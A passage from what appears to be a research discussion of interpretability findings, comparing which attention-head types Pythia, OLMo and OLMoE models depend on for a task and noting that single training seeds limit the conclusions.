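| Pythia 1B | Previous-token | −82 points | −82 points |
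| OLMo 1B | S-inhibition | −32 points | +6 points |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | Name-mover | −18 points | +26 points |

Across this task and three others, no two of the twelve combinations of model and task depended on the same type of head to a similar degree. Models that behave similarly can therefore rely on different mechanisms, as the hidden-difference hypothesis requires. But Xu tested only one trained copy of each model. Without a second seed of Pythia 1B, we cannot tell how much of the contrast comes from architecture and data and how much would appear between any two runs.

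There is no well-known case of a developer publishing two full training runs of a frontier model that differ only in seed, so even a comparison of outputs is missing for the largest models. The largest models discussed here that were trained from several seeds are the 9.7-billion-parameter Delphi models, and the evidence from them covers only their predictions.
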